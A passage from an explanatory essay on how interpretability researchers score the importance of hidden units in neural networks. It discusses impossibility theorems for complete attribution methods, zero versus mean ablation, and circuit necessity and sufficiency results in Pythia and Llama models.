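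This is a real result, but it probably won't persuade anyone who preferred ½ and ½. Such a person thinks two units deserve equal credit if either one alone is enough, which contradicts proportionality. For this network, assuming the axiom is very close to assuming the answer. Axioms are more persuasive when people accept them before seeing which scores they lead to.

All of these theorems also take the baseline as given. Lundstrom and colleagues formulate matching axioms for methods that average over a distribution of baselines. Completeness, for example, becomes

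$$\sum_i s_i=F(x)-\mathbb{E}\,F(X'),$$

where $X'$ is a randomly drawn baseline. Integrated gradients averaged over the baselines satisfies this for every distribution, whether it contains black images, noise or training photographs. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer one distribution to another. Nor, as we saw earlier, do the theorems cover conductance.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

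Completeness also has a cost. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that complete scores can be useless for predicting what happens near the actual input. The theorems concern input features, but a single hidden unit is enough to see why they hold. Let its activation be 2 and its baseline 0, and suppose the later layers compute one of three functions, with straight lines between the points shown:

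| Function | At 0 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 2.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |

When there is only one unit to score, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. A and B therefore have the same score, although raising the unit raises the output of A and lowers that of B. A and C are identical from 1.5 to 2.5, but their scores have opposite signs. So a positive score doesn't imply that raising the unit raises the output.

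To extend this to many features, Bilodeau and colleagues add a condition they call linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score must be the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-value methods, both satisfy this condition. The researchers' central theorem is that, for any local behaviour of a feature and any number, a sufficiently rich class of models contains one in which the feature has that behaviour and that number as its score.

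Suppose someone sees only the score of 1 and has to decide between A and B. If they choose B with probability $r$, they are right with probability $1-r$ when the answer is A and with probability $r$ when it is B. These two probabilities sum to 1, the same as for a coin flip. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the scores can guarantee a larger sum over all models in the class.

A single model is enough to break that guarantee, but the scores could be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, they show that the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated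 gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at identifying features to which the output was unusually sensitive. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

The theorems have limits that matter for hidden units. They need a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question, and a model class flexible enough to bend between the two. They don't apply to scores that aren't complete, such as those of RelP with activation differences. Nor do they concern the effect of returning a unit to its baseline. In the table above, the score of 1 for A and B is exactly the drop in output when the unit goes from 2 to 0. Much of the work on language models measures just this kind of change, so the theorem is no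 objection to using complete scores there. (With several units the prediction can fail anyway, as it does for $h_1$ and $h_2$, because of the interaction.)

For very small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues find that the plain gradient succeeds where the complete methods fail. Their proposition needs a slight correction because, as printed, it chooses one size of change for the whole class of models, but a function can be flat at the input and start rising just inside that distance. The proposition holds if the size of the change may depend on the model. The corrected version gives a fairer view of the zeros in the first table. At $x=2$, a very small change to $h_1$ or $h_2$ doesn't affect the output, so conductance's score of 1 for $h_1$ would mislead anyone interested in such changes.

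They advise defining the task first and then querying the model directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. For hidden units, this means intervening on their activations.

### Whether interventions can choose

An intervention also involves choices, and these can determine whether units appear indispensable or irrelevant. Suppose the small network receives $x=0$ and $x=2$ equally often. The mean activations are then 1 for $h_1$ and ½ for $h_2$. At $x=2$, setting both units to zero (zero ablation) lowers the output from 1 to 0, but setting both to their means (mean ablation) leaves it at $\min(1,\,1.5)=1$.

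Experiments are needed to show how common such cases are in real models. Li and Subramani repeated theirs with mean ablation, using means over the altered prompts. For sets of attention heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97. For sets of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 when the neurons were chosen with integrated gradients and 0.80 when they were chosen with RelP. The neuron sets looked somewhat more specific to their tasks under mean ablation. The conclusions held, although the figures for individual models sometimes changed quite a lot.

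The advantage of an intervention is that it tests a claim we can state in full. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* has a good example. Its circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Let $G$ be the average log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and $G'$ the same difference when the subject changes from singular to plural or back. The researchers define

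$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{mean}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swap}}}{G-G'}.$$

For $G_{\text{mean}}$ they set the circuit to its mean activations, and for $G_{\text{swap}}$ they gave it its activations from the sentence with the other subject. On the test sentences, $G$ was 3.48 and $G'$ was −3.48. Ablating the circuit reduced the gap to 0.76, so its necessity is $2.72/3.48$, or 78%. Swapping the activations took the gap to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 83%.

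These percentages don't depend on how the researchers found the circuit. They took most of their candidates from RelP, added a few neurons from another method, and pruned the list. Even if RelP's rules were entirely arbitrary, the 18 neurons and the head would still have this effect. In this sense, the intervention shows that these units matter, which no argument about baselines could show.

Choosing a rule does not fully settle which units outside the circuit matter. The researchers say that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about the subject's number. They excluded the first MLP layer at the subject's position because ablating it damaged the model's predictions generally, but they suspect that this layer constructs the information. Describing the 18 neurons as the ones that matter therefore leaves out a layer on which they may all depend.

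Redundancy is a problem for interventions too, though a smaller one if researchers test units in groups. A pruning procedure that starts with both $h_1$ and $h_2$ and checks whether the remaining units are necessary would keep them both. But gradient times activation scores both units 0, so a shortlist based on it would omit them. The choice of rule therefore affects the conclusion here by determining which units researchers test.

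### How much the choices change a ranking

The Pythia study also measured how far some of these choices matter in practice. The researchers scored neurons on 400 pairs of sentences with RelP, then changed one choice at a time and compared the highest-ranked neurons:

| Choice | Shared among the top 50 | Shared among the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline or activation difference | 50, in the same order | 944 |
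| Direct or total effects | 42 | 356 |
| RelP or integrated gradients | 44 | not reported |

The choice of baseline made little difference. One likely reason is that the circuit's neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural subjects, while their activations on singular subjects are about the same as on words that aren't nouns. If those activations are close to zero, subtracting them changes little. The baseline may matter more for a behaviour in which neurons are active on both prompts to different degrees.

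The rankings by direct and total effect diverge further down the list, and their top 1,024 neurons have only 356 in common. Two random selections of that size from the model's 131,072 neurons would share about 8, so the overlap is far above chance, but about two thirds of each list is missing from the other. The researchers write that there is "no clear unbiased choice" between the two effects, because each has the drawback it had in the example of $a$ and $b$.

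Surprisingly, the two long lists did almost equally well in interventions. Together with the relevant attention heads, the 1,024 neurons chosen by direct effects had a necessity of 97.6% and a sufficiency of 98.7%, while those chosen by total effects reached 94.9% on both. The heads account for much of this, since the main one has a necessity of 67% by itself. Under either ranking, the top 16 neurons recovered over half of what the full list added to the heads. The simplest explanation is that the important neurons are in both lists and the rest make little difference. Alternatively, different neurons in the two lists may perform the same function, as $h_1$ and $h_2$ do, and the overlap figures can't rule this out.

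All 18 neurons of the final circuit ranked in the top 35 by direct effects, total effects and integrated gradients. The direct-effects ranking is somewhat less impressive because the researchers had used it to find candidates. The integrated-gradients ranking is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on what RelP freezes.

This agreement seems to conflict with Li and Subramani's finding that the neurons chosen by RelP and by integrated gradients overlap by only 16%. On the same scale, 44 of 50 is 79%. The studies differ in at least two ways that could explain this. The Pythia researchers averaged scores over sentences with one grammatical pattern and looked at the very top of the list, while Li and Subramani took the top tenth of all neurons on each example. Li and Subramani also moved the input along the path, whereas the Pythia researchers moved the neurons' activations. The long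 lists for direct and total effects overlap by only 21% on the same scale, so switching between the two effects within RelP can change a long list of neurons almost as much as replacing RelP with integrated gradients.

### Whether the same units matter each time

A score describes one input, but researchers usually want to know which units matter for a task. Li and Subramani define consistency as the share of an example's selected units that recur on at least half of all examples. As we saw, this share is very small for neurons. They also measured necessity differently from the Pythia study. They took the accuracy lost by removing the task's units, subtracted the loss from removing a random set of the same size, and divided the result by the original accuracy.

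| | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Consistency, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, heads and MLP layers | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Necessity, neurons | 0.49 | 0.50 |

(The consistency figures are medians and the necessity figures are means.)

With both RelP and integrated gradients, the larger units (heads and layers) recur from example to example, while neurons mostly don't. Taking fewer or more neurons per example didn't remove this difference. Under both methods, the selected neurons are much more specific to a task than the selected heads and layers.

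Necessity for heads and layers does depend on the method (0.56 against 0.11). Part of this gap may come from the random sets used for comparison, which were supposed to contain the same mixture of heads and MLP layers as the circuit. But for addition in Llama 3.2 3B, integrated gradients selected all 28 MLP layers, so none were left for the random set. Removing MLP layers tends to do more damage than removing heads, which would make the circuit look especially important.

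Low specificity is a reason to reconsider what "matter" means. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the integrated-gradients circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker that opens every text. These components matter to addition in the sense that it fails without them, but the other tasks fail too. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the rest of the tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Editing one behaviour requires units like those exclusive to addition, but an explanation of how the model produces an answer can't leave out a layer just because other tasks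 use it too.

Averaging over examples can also hide units that matter. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani removed the 256 autoencoder features that recurred across prompts of the John-and-Mary kind, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each prompt's own highest-scoring features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least a hundred thousand times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, but the second test removed roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, and the larger number may explain some of the damage.
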